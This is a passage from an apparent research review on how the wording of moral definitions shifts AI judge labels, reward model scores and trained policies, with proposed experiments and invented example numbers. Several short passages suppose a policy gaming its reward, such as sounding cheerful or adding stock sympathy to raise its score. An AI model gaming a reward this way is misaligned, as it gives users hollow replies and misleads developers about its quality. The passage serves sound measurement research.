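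This doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses, because some criteria are hard to meet and a classifier can learn which ones. But a strict definition of care could lower every reply's score in the same way, and $g(d)$ represents this effect in the formula above.

These results may not apply to moral rewards, for two reasons. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model by current standards, and a stronger judge would probably follow its criteria better. Medical criteria are also narrower than moral definitions, which may make them easier to apply.

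### Positive or negative, behaviour or trait

Much of the research on how to phrase principles comes from constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judge compares responses according to written principles and its choices become training data for another model. *C3AI* (2025) studied how to select and word these principles. It found that positively framed principles describing behaviour matched human preferences more closely than negatively framed principles or principles describing traits. After training, however, models followed the negatively framed principles better than the positively framed ones.

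Positive and negative versions of a moral criterion are often not paraphrases, which could explain part of such a difference. An example with care shows why:

| Criterion | Comforts someone who is grieving | Gives train times | Mocks someone who is grieving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply comforts or protects the person | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The reply does not hurt the person | Met | Met | Not met |

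Any harmless response meets the negative criterion, much as Dognin and colleagues counted neutral judgements as good. Training on this criterion would teach a policy to avoid mockery but would not reward comfort over a timetable. The criterion is also easier to meet, because a model can do so by saying less. A developer who changes "protects" to "does not hurt" should expect different rewards, and shouldn't count the difference as unwanted sensitivity to wording.

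Choosing whether a definition names a trait or describes behaviour raises a similar problem. "The reply is compassionate" names a trait, so the judge has to decide what compassion looks like. "The reply acknowledges the person's distress before giving advice" describes something the judge can check, which may make verdicts more consistent, but it leaves out other ways of being compassionate, such as offering practical help straight away. A policy could also learn to open every reply with the same sentence of sympathy.

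### How much detail should a principle contain?

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, an early Anthropic study, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models with AI feedback based on a single general principle, which amounted to doing what is best for humanity. They compared this with feedback based on principles that targeted particular problems, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation.

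The largest models tested generalised from the broad principle: they became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention it. More detailed principles still gave finer control over specific kinds of harm. The models date from 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Because the general and specific principles differed in content, it also doesn't show that two phrasings of one principle have the same effect.

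The result suggests that a capable judge may use its own concept of a value such as care to fill in much of what a short definition leaves out. That concept then determines the labels in cases the definition doesn't cover. A longer definition may add little if the judge's concept matches the one the developer wants, but otherwise the definition has to settle the disputed cases explicitly.

*AIR* (2025) separately examined how three parts of a preference dataset affect the models trained on it: how an AI judge annotates the responses, which prompts are chosen and which responses are paired. For annotation, the study favoured simply having the judge score each response over more elaborate procedures. This suggests that more guidance for the judge may not always produce better training data.

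The study reports an average gain of 5.3 points from combining its preferred choices for all three parts, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the annotation prompt. It also measured general performance. A judge may already be able to identify helpful answers, and detailed guidance could interfere with that. By contrast, Röttger and colleagues' human annotators agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines. A project that defines fairness as proportionality may need detailed guidance because the judge has to apply one contested meaning.

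### Steering a reward model with a value profile

A developer can describe a particular user's values in the input, instead of defining one value for everyone, and ask a reward model to score replies accordingly. *EValueSteer* (2025) tests this with 165,888 synthetic response pairs. The pairs vary along four value dimensions (traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression) and four style dimensions (verbosity, readability, confidence and warmth). Given a user's profile and two responses, the model has to choose the response that fits the user.

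The study tested six language models and reward models. When the input contained only the relevant value and style preferences, the best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time. When it contained the user's full profile, even the best were correct less than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could evidently apply written preferences but had trouble picking out the relevant ones from a longer description.

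The difference would persist if these choices were used as training labels. With $\beta=1$ and a starting model that favours neither response, the ideal policy would give the user's preferred response 99% of the time if the labels were based on the relevant preferences, but at most 75% if they were based on full profiles.

The synthetic pairs are probably easier to judge than ordinary replies, because each response was written to express a known combination of values and style. In real conversations, a reply may support tradition in one sentence and independence in the next. Success with a relevant preference also doesn't show how a model would handle two definitions of the same value, since the distinction between tradition and self-expression is much coarser than the one between equality and proportionality.

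The result fits how Gemma performed with relevant and random entries. A model given definitions of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty together must identify which one applies before scoring a reply. If the developer only wants a care score, giving the model the care definition alone removes that step, although the model may then detect care in replies where another value matters more.

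## How much of a value score comes from something other than the value's wording?

Suppose a developer trains two reward models for care, using a different definition to collect the labels for each, and the models score the same replies differently. The difference may come from the definitions, but it may also come from different base models or differently phrased test prompts. Annotators may also have happened to choose more cheerful replies under one definition, so that one model learned to reward cheerfulness.

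In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay near a sick parent. The table shows how much higher the care reward is for advice to stay than for advice to go. Llama and Gemma are families of language models from Meta and Google, respectively.

| Base model | Definition A | Definition B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemma | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A developer who trained only a Llama model with definition A and a Gemma model with definition B would see the gap grow by 0.4 and might attribute the whole increase to the new definition. In the full table, the change of definition accounts for 0.1 of the increase and the change of base model for 0.3.

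The studies discussed here don't measure what percentage of a moral reward model's scores comes from the value's wording, but they do show which other influences a wording experiment has to control for.

### Love or freedom: the influence of the base model

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process, and each model has between 128,000 and 256,000 of them. One developer built reward models on both Gemma and Llama. The Gemma version scored variations of "love" highest, while the Llama version's top answer was "freedom".

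On its own, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how similarly the ten models ranked the tokens. But it added little once the analysis included each model's position on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. The three highest-ranked models in the sample were all built on Gemma, so ten models were too few to separate the effect of base model from that of RewardBench position.

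Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the difference more systematically. They compared how ten reward models ranked words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst. Psychologists had sorted the words into agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" or "skills") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" or "friends").

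For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. The preference for agency words is relative, since Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

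The same reward models also differed on words from a dictionary of moral foundations. When the question asked for the best thing, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, and Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the group that ranked the words higher was the same under both questions, which looks more like a general tendency to rank those words highly than a moral preference.

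#### Where the difference comes from

The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training on instructions or preferences. To study the difference directly, Christian and colleagues used the ideal-policy formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

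where $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt. With Gemma as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and Llama as $\pi_\star$, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" then ranked first out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and those ten words ranked highest.

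#### How much does more training data help?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training but never closed. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the source of the data mattered little. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially.

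That number isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and it still differed from Llama at the largest amount of data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team chose a training method that preserved some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

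These results may not apply directly to a reward model for care. The datasets recorded which chatbot reply people preferred overall, and probably contained little evidence about whether love is better than freedom. Labels that directly concern care might override the base model's preferences sooner. But moral datasets are often small. The largest training set that Liu and colleagues took from the Moral Integrity Corpus had 23,500 examples. One-word answers are also very different from ordinary advice, although longer answers in the 2025 study showed similar patterns.

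A wording experiment should therefore use the same base model for both definitions, and then repeat the comparison with a base model from another family. If definition B raises the score for staying near the parent on both Llama and Gemma, the result is less likely to depend on one model's existing preferences.

Test replies should also come from several language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank replies written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for differences in training data. If Llama wrote all the test replies, a comparison between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models could partly measure this preference.

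The base model can influence the final policy twice, through the reward model and through the language model the policy starts from. Suppose a Gemma policy initially favours advice to stay by 2 to 1, and a Gemma-based reward model scores that advice 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy favours staying by $2e$ to 1, or about 5.4 to 1. The KL penalty can't correct this, because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that already favoured staying.

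### Best is not the opposite of worst

A reward model's input includes the user's question, so the phrasing of test prompts can affect its scores too. Christian and colleagues (2025) compared scores for prompts about the "greatest", "best" and "worst" thing ever. Scores for "greatest" and "best" were highly correlated in every model. This is encouraging for paraphrases, although the prompts contained no value definition.

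Many tokens, such as fragments of computer code, scored badly as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The scores for "worst" were therefore not simply the reverse of those for "best". A reward model's score seems to reflect whether something is a suitable answer as well as whether it is good or bad.

The question also affected which words the models distinguished most sharply. For "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. For "worst", five models showed the opposite pattern. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking annotators only which reply is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies, but they didn't test this.

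For care, "What is the kindest thing I could do for my neighbour?" and "What is the cruellest thing I could do to my neighbour?" could give different impressions of the same reward model. Both definitions need the same test prompts, with several phrasings of each question and both positive and negative versions. Otherwise, a developer who tests one definition mainly on questions about kindness and the other mainly on questions about cruelty may mistake the effect of the questions for an effect of the definitions. (Reversing the prompt is different from reversing the criterion given to an AI judge, which the previous section covered.)

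Common words also tended to score higher, even as answers to "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this effect for "best" and "greatest". After controlling for how positive or negative each word was, the researchers still found the effect in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A test of care should therefore not always pair a reply in everyday language with one that uses rare words such as "beneficence".

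### Do scores with different names measure different things?

Some reward models, such as ArmoRM, produce several named scores. ArmoRM has 19, with names such as helpfulness and honesty, and combines them into one reward. But scores with different names may measure much the same thing. If a score called "care" mostly tracks general quality, rewording the definition of care may have little effect on it.

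*reward-lens* (2026) examined ArmoRM and Skywork, a reward model with only one output. In each model, it identified the ten internal components that contributed most to the scores for each of four qualities, including helpfulness, safety and correctness. Any two qualities had nine or ten of their top ten components in common in Skywork, and six to eight in ArmoRM. The components behind ArmoRM's named outputs therefore seem somewhat specialised, but many are shared.

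Shared components don't prove that two scores mean the same thing. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the neurons most specific to a helpfulness reward model with those most specific to a harmlessness reward model. About 50% of the neurons in the two sets combined were in both, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons, yet the two models behaved differently. Some of the overlap may come from the base model, if both reward models started from the same one.

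Scores can also overlap when one AI judge rates several qualities and its general impression of a text influences scores that are supposed to be separate. This is called a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve AI judges on essays and measured how strongly their scores for different traits still correlated after a statistical adjustment for genuine differences between essays. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

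These numbers depend heavily on the adjustment. Correlations for the same human raters were between 0 and 0.26 when the study analysed the raters alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it analysed them together with the AI judges. A developer who wants to know whether a new definition makes care overlap more with honesty should therefore analyse the scores from the old and new definitions in the same way.

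A high correlation between two scores may also come from the test replies. Good advice is often both kind and honest, so accurate scores for care and honesty would tend to rise together. To separate them, a test needs replies that differ in one quality at a time. For the colleague with the weak presentation, it could include four:

| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | Gently points out the main weakness | Warmly calls the presentation perfect |
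| Uncaring | Bluntly lists every weakness | Mockingly invents a weakness |

The care score should differ mainly between the rows, and the honesty score between the columns. If a new definition of care changes the honesty score as much as the care score, the two outputs aren't measuring separate values. Some people consider a comforting lie uncaring, so a developer may first have to specify in the definition how to treat such cases.

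### When moral goodness affects other scores

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep moral goodness separate from good grammar and high prices. They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. In another set, they mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. People's moral and grammar ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05).

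In several models, moral and grammar ratings rose and fell together. Comparing each rating with human judgements shows that moral content affected the grammar ratings more than grammar affected the moral ratings. The table gives these correlations for some of the models.

| Model | Moral ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and human moral ratings |
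|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Grammar had almost no effect on the moral ratings. But on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29. When Cho and colleagues suppressed the model's internal direction for morality, its grammar and price ratings became more accurate, which supports the view that moral content was interfering with them.

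The grammar effect occurred mainly in open models, though not in Qwen 3 32B. The closed models didn't show it, but morality influenced the price ratings of some small closed models. The large closed models showed neither effect in their ratings.

These ratings came from language models, not trained reward models, and most of the actions were clearly good or clearly bad. Grammar might influence moral ratings more when two replies differ only slightly in care. A wording experiment can test this by adding a few grammatical errors to some test replies and seeing whether their care scores change.

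The results also suggest a control for AI judges that give several scores, which is to reword the definition of care and check that the grammar score for the same reply doesn't change. If it does, the new wording has affected something broader than the judge's concept of care. A reward that combines care and writing quality could then count kindness twice.

### Reward models that disagree with their own labels

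Even with a fixed definition and base model, a reward model may not learn its labels fully. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a small reward model trained on data that included 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies with an earlier version not trained on these pairs. People had chosen the more helpful or less harmful reply in each pair. Training raised agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%, so the model still preferred the rejected reply in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the human choice and the later one did not.

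Noisy labels probably explain part of this. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it found no difference between the two replies in 73% of pairs. Where it favoured one reply, its choice matched the human one in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. Some of the human choices may have been mistakes, or the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may apply a similar standard of helpfulness that differs from the annotators'.

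Two reward models can disagree because they learned their labels imperfectly, and this can look like an effect of wording. If both were trained on identical labels, each matched 74% of them, and their errors were independent, they would prefer different replies in $2\times0.74\times0.26$, or about 38%, of pairs. Real models make many of the same errors, so the figure would normally be lower. Developers testing the effect of wording therefore need to train two reward models under the *same* definition as a baseline, and report how well each model fits its own labels.

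#### Positive tone and other companions of a value

A reward model can also learn to reward traits that tend to accompany a value in its training data. Revel and colleagues estimated how much each of 19 features contributed to a reward model's scores, holding the other features constant. Harmlessness had become the strongest influence, with a harmless reply scoring 2.09 points higher than a harmful one. But the model also rewarded eloquence and a positive tone.

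To test tone more directly, the researchers had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style without changing their meaning. They kept only the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected reply were 1.13 times as high if the preferred reply had become less positive, and 1.12 times as high if the rejected reply had become more positive.

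These effects are small. If the model would otherwise switch in 10% of pairs, odds 1.13 times as high would raise that to about 11%. But a policy trained on such a reward could learn to sound cheerful whenever this raises its score slightly. The reward model had only 435 million parameters, so a larger one might behave differently.

Words for social groups can have a similar effect. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where visitors, who weren't a representative sample, rank things, people and concepts against one another. "Black people" came about 200th among more than 7,000 items in the human ranking, but about 6,600th on average in the models'. The researchers suggest that words for minorities often appear in rejected or unsafe replies in training data, so reward models learn to give the words themselves low scores.

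For care, the corresponding control is to write a cheerful and a neutral version of each test reply, and to vary the social groups it mentions. Suppose definition A describes caring replies as "warm" and definition B describes them as replies that "protect people from harm". If the two reward models' scores differ only when the replies differ in tone, the model trained on definition A has mainly learned to reward warmth. That may be what the developer wanted, since warmth is part of the definition. If neither definition mentions tone, the same result would suggest that the training examples differ in a way that has little to do with care.

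## How can sensitivity to wording be measured?

To measure the effect of a value's wording, a developer has to change the definition, keep everything else the same, and trace the effect through the annotations, the reward models and the policies. No published study seems to do all of this for a moral value, but researchers have tested most of the steps separately, and their methods could be combined into one experiment.

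Take fairness as an example, with three wordings of one definition and a fourth definition that means something else:

| Role | Definition |
|---|---|
| First wording | A fair reply gives everyone involved an equal share. |
| Second wording | A reply is fair if it divides things equally among the people involved. |
| Third wording | Fairness means that all the people concerned get the same amount. |
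| Contrasting definition | A fair reply gives everyone involved a share that matches what they contributed. |

### Checking that the paraphrases share a meaning

A developer should decide which definitions mean the same thing before anyone labels a reply. Otherwise, someone can always argue afterwards that the labels changed because the definitions differed in meaning.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested sensitivity to wording in models that score how well a robot has followed a written instruction. They paraphrased instructions by swapping words, changing the sentence structure, or describing the goal instead of the action. Three language models then checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded any that at least one model flagged as different in meaning. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, this check removed 24 of the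 25 that at least one of two people had rejected, as well as 17 that both had accepted.

Moral definitions are harder to compare than "put the radish in the bowl", but a project needs only a few of them, so people can check every one. Asking reviewers to look for a reply that satisfies one definition but not the other is better than asking whether the two mean the same thing. For example, reviewers might ask whether a colleague who did no work on the project is one of "the people concerned" but not one of those "involved". If so, the third wording needs another draft.

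The contrasting definition should change only the point at issue. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) does this with sets of written principles for language models, reversing which of two values takes priority and leaving the other clauses alone. Each clause has three wordings and the clauses appear in five orders, so the researchers can check whether the reversal works with every wording and order.

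### Comparing the annotations

Each annotator should see one randomly assigned definition, and annotators should label the same replies under every definition, as in Kern and colleagues' experiment on layouts. Two separate groups of annotators should use each definition. The difference between their labels shows how much labels vary when the wording stays the same.

Removing careless annotators can undo random assignment if one definition bores or confuses more people than another. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, dealt with this by giving each removed participant's exact set of comparisons to a replacement. The removal rule can also change the results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm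 changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer should therefore fix the rule in advance and apply it to every definition.

The simplest measure of a wording's effect is the difference in label rates, $p_B-p_A$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of positive labels under wordings A and B. It can miss large changes that cancel out. If wording B raises approval of one reply from 50% to 70% and lowers approval of another from 70% to 50%, the difference is zero.

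Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on individual replies:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is how often two labels for the same reply differ and $D_e$ is how often two labels drawn from the whole dataset would differ. If two annotators disagree on 20% of replies and would disagree on 50% by chance, alpha is 0.6.

Alpha within each group shows whether people apply a definition consistently. To see the effect of wording, a developer can compare how often two annotators disagree when they have different wordings and when they have the same one. For $n$ replies, where $p_{i,A}$ is the share of annotators who approve of reply $i$ under wording A, the excess disagreement is

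$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_{i,A}-p_{i,B}\right)^2$$

For the two replies above, pairs of annotators given the same wording disagree 46% of the time, and pairs given different wordings disagree 50% of the time. This is an excess of 4 points, even though the label rates are equal. With only a few annotators per reply, counting actual disagreements is safer than putting the observed shares into the formula, because noise in the shares makes the squares too large.

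Confidence intervals for these measures should come from resampling annotators, with each person's labels kept together, because one strict annotator can shift many labels at once. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on second-language teaching, attributes 27–33% of the variance in its human ratings to differences in rater severity.

People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Moral judgements may be steadier than these comparisons, which were about personalised answers, but a project can check by having its own annotators repeat a few dozen comparisons.

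### Comparing the reward models

The next step is to train reward models on each set of labels, using at least two base models and several random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. All the reward models then score the same new replies.

Scores should be compared only between responses to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change a Bradley-Terry model's predictions. A correlation between scores across prompts would therefore partly measure those constants.

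For $n$ replies to one prompt, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the ranks that two reward models give reply $j$. If they rank five replies identically except for swapping the top two, $\rho$ is 0.9. The developer averages this over prompts.

The flip rate is easier to interpret. Write $g_a$ for the gap that reward model $a$ leaves between two replies, $r_a(x,y_1)-r_a(x,y_2)$. Over $N$ pairs, the flip rate between models $a$ and $b$ is

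$$F(a,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[g_{a,i}\,g_{b,i}<0\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two gaps have opposite signs. For example, swapping the top two of five replies flips one of the ten pairs, or 10%. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses the same idea to compare three public reward models. Each model ranks ten replies to a prompt, and the measure is the share of the 45 pairs that two models order differently.

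There is more than one way to calculate a flip rate when a test uses several paraphrases. Jeung and colleagues report two, both based on whether a model judges a robot's attempt to be a success or a failure. With the most heavily reworded instructions, 10.1% of paraphrases changed the verdict GPT-5.1 gave under the original instruction, while 30.0% of attempts were judged a success under some paraphrases and a failure under others. The second figure can rise but not fall as a developer tries more paraphrases, so it means little unless the number of paraphrases is also reported.

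A flip rate also ignores how much the gap changes. A change from 0.01 to −0.01 counts as a flip, but a change from 0.3 to 0.1 doesn't, even though it affects a policy far more. The ideal-policy formula gives a measure of size to use alongside the flip rate, $|g_b-g_a|/\beta$, which is how far the log odds between two replies would move.

### Why seeds provide the baseline

Reward models trained on identical labels can still disagree. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models, using five seeds on each of five base models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Accuracy on ordinary test data varied by about one percentage point, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. These were small models from 2023, but newer reward models also vary with the seed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*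 (2026), results on a test with several equally good answers varied by 0.072 across five seeds, and by only 0.008 across repeated runs with one seed.

A flip rate of 14% between two paraphrases can't be interpreted until the developer knows the flip rate between models trained on the same wording with different seeds. The developer needs to measure this baseline on the same test pairs, because seed noise depends on the subject. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models identically and found that the gap between two replies' scores had an average variance of 2.37 on chat questions but 0.09 on reasoning questions. Questions about fairness are probably more like the chat questions than the reasoning ones.

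A baseline that varies only the random seed is slightly too low, because models trained on two paraphrases also learned from different annotators. The fairest baseline uses the second group of annotators for each wording to compare two models that share a wording but differ in both seed and annotators.

### Pairs whose correct answer should reverse

A reward model's stability under paraphrase is a good sign only if its rankings change when the meaning does. A model that scored replies by their length would rank them the same way under all three wordings of fairness, but also under the contrasting definition. The same caution applies to AI judges, and Bagaria and colleagues reversed a judge's criterion to check whether the judge followed it.

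A policy can also be stable for the wrong reason. The policy that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on moral arguments became much less affected by the order of the options. But when it was given a personal dispute from each side in turn, it favoured whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, barely down from 45.3% before training.

The experiment therefore needs pairs of replies in which the better reply depends on which of the two definitions is used. For Mira and Tom's bonus, one reply could recommend €500 each and the other €900 for Mira and €100 for Tom. As with the paraphrases, people should confirm which reply is better under each definition before any model scores the pair.

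*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar test for reward models that read a user's past choices. It reverses those choices, keeps only cases where the correct answer clearly reverses too, and counts only pairs that the model ranked correctly before the reversal. Without this last condition, a model that switched from one wrong answer to another would count as responsive.

With fixed reward models, the test compares two models trained on labels collected under different definitions. If the models' preferences don't reverse where they should, the annotators may have ignored the instructions. Researchers can check this by measuring how often the majority label reversed on the same pairs.

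An experiment should test both small edits to the wording and changes of meaning, because the small edits can have effects just as large. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two equally qualified candidates was *likely* to succeed and which *should*. They scored how much more often each model treated the candidates equally when the question used "should". The highest average score was 0.55. In a simplified prompt, removing a single word never changed the sign of a model's score but moved it by up to 0.46.

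### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer tests reward models for fairness on 200 ordinary pairs and on 50 pairs whose ranking should reverse under the contrasting definition. The model trained on the first wording ranks all 50 correctly.

| Comparison | Pairs that flipped | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, different seeds | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Two paraphrases | 28 of 200 | 14% |
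| Contrasting definition | 20 of 50 | 40% |

The paraphrases flipped 8 points more pairs than the seeds did. If we treat the two flip rates as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{200}+\frac{0.14\times0.86}{200}}\approx0.030$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. Both rates come from the same 200 pairs, however, so the true interval depends on the overlap. If all 12 pairs that flipped between seeds also flipped between paraphrases, it narrows to about 4 to 12 points.

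The excess is therefore probably real, but it could be trivial or fairly serious. It may also include differences between annotators, unless the 6% baseline used separate groups of annotators. The interval only accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test pairs. The comparison used one pair of seeds and one pair of paraphrases, so a different pair of either could give a different result, and adding more replies would not remove that uncertainty.

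Of the 50 pairs that should have reversed, 30 didn't, a miss rate of 60% (95% interval about 46% to 74%). This is the more serious result because anyone who rewrote the definition to reward contribution would get a model that still favoured equal shares in most of the cases the change should affect. Some of the 20 reversals may also be due to chance, since a change of seed alone might have flipped three of the 50 pairs (6%).

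So the reward model responds slightly to changes that should have no effect, and its response to a change that should matter a lot is too small. If the annotators' majority judgement reversed on 45 of the 50 pairs, the labels contained the information but the model failed to learn it, and more varied training examples might help. If the majority reversed on only 22, the instructions need work first.

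### Comparing the policies

The last stage is to train policies on the reward models and score each policy with every reward model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* does this on a small scale by steering a model's replies with one reward model and scoring them with another. A win rate is the safest score, because different reward models use different scales. For policy $j$ and reward model $k$, it is the share of prompts on which $k$ prefers the policy's reply $y_j$ to the starting model's reply $y_{\text{ref}}$:

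$$M_{jk}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\left[r_k(x,y_j)>r_k(x,y_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

An invented set of results might look like this:

| Policy trained on | Scored by first wording | Scored by second wording | Scored by contrasting definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 80% | 73% | 44% |
| Second wording | 74% | 79% | 46% |
| Contrasting definition | 43% | 45% | 78% |

The scoring model should always be trained with a new seed, even when its wording matches the wording used to train the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward model rated its own top choices more highly than other reward models did, so reusing the policy's reward model would inflate the scores on the diagonal, where the wordings match. In the first row, the score drops by 7 points for a paraphrase and 36 for the contrasting definition, which suggests that these policies mostly follow the meaning of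 the definition rather than its exact wording.

Policies also need to be trained with several seeds. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares models trained on three versions of a constitution, a set of written principles. In one setting, the measured rate ranged from 23.9% to 69.5% across training runs for the version that grounds its rules in values, and from 18.6% to 32.4% and 56.7% to 58.6% for the other two. Comparing one run of each version could therefore have ranked them differently.

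Cross-scoring can't detect a fault that all the reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long, unresponsive reply that every reward model in a group scored well. People therefore have to compare the policies' replies too, in random order and without knowing which policy wrote which. They should judge by a stated definition. If one policy wins a share $q$ of $n$ comparisons, the standard error of $q$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, so 300 prompts give a margin of about 6 points either way.

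Two paraphrase policies that score 50% against each other are equally fair on average, but they may still give different advice to the same person. The developer should therefore also count how often one policy recommends an equal split and the other doesn't. An AI judge may be good enough for that count. In the study of job candidates and similar cases, a person who couldn't see the AI judge's labels agreed with 98.8% of them, though the task was to identify who got the better outcome, not to judge whether it was fair.

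### Dividing the variance

Flip rates show that reward models disagree, and a variance decomposition estimates how much each part of the experiment contributes. It works on the gaps between replies, which the developer first divides by each model's standard deviation to put them on one scale. For a given pair of replies, the gap is a sum:

$$g=G+W+A+B+WB+S$$

$G$ is the pair's average gap. The other terms are the shifts due to wording, annotators, base model, the combination of wording and base model, and seed. The equation should include only the three equivalent wordings, because the contrasting definition is meant to change the gaps.

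If these shifts are independent, half the average squared difference between two reward models' gaps equals the sum of the variances for everything they don't share. With invented numbers:

| The two reward models differ in | Half the mean squared difference | Variances included |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.10 | $S$ |
| Seed, annotators | 0.16 | $S+A$ |
| Seed, annotators, wording | 0.24 | $S+A+W+WB$ |
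| Seed, base model | 0.30 | $S+B+WB$ |
| All four | 0.40 | $S+A+W+B+WB$ |

Subtracting the rows gives 0.10 for seed, 0.06 for annotators, 0.04 for wording, 0.16 for base model and 0.04 for the combination of wording and base model. Wording by itself causes a tenth of the variation between models, and another tenth arises because the same rewording affects the two base models differently. A mixed-effects model can estimate all of these at once.

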